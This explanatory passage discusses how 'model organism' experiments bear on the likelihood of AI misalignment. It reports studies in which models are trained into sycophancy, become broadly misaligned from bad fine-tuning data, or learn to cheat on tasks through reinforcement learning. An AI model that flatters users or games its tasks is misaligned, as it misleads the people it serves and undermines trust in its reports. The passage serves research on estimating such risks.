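Researchers often train a model to have a dangerous trait so they can study it, and they call the result a model organism. It shows that a particular kind of training is enough to produce the trait under the conditions of the experiment. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, about 20 examples were enough to make models with 7 to 20 billion parameters sycophantic, meaning they tell users what they want to hear. But the researchers chose those examples to produce sycophancy and trained on them ten times, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training would do the same.

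The chance that ordinary training produces a trait by a known recipe is

P(training meets the recipe's conditions) × P(trait | those conditions).

A model organism provides evidence only about how often a recipe produces the trait once its conditions are met. If a recipe works half the time but only one training run in a thousand meets its conditions, it will produce the trait in one run in 2,000. Drake and Eberstadt cite an experiment in which OpenAI's researchers mixed good and bad training data for GPT-4o. Broad misalignment appeared only when about 75% of the code was incorrect, but about 25% was enough for health advice. A company that checks its data may never come close to 75%, though it might reach 25% in a small, specialised data set.

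MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment is closer to ordinary training because the tasks were real and the model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. But the researchers had told the model about ways to cheat and had picked tasks where cheating worked, so even this experiment doesn't show how often wider misbehaviour would arise in normal development. To estimate that, researchers would need to count how often models discover such cheats without help, and then test those models for wider misbehaviour.
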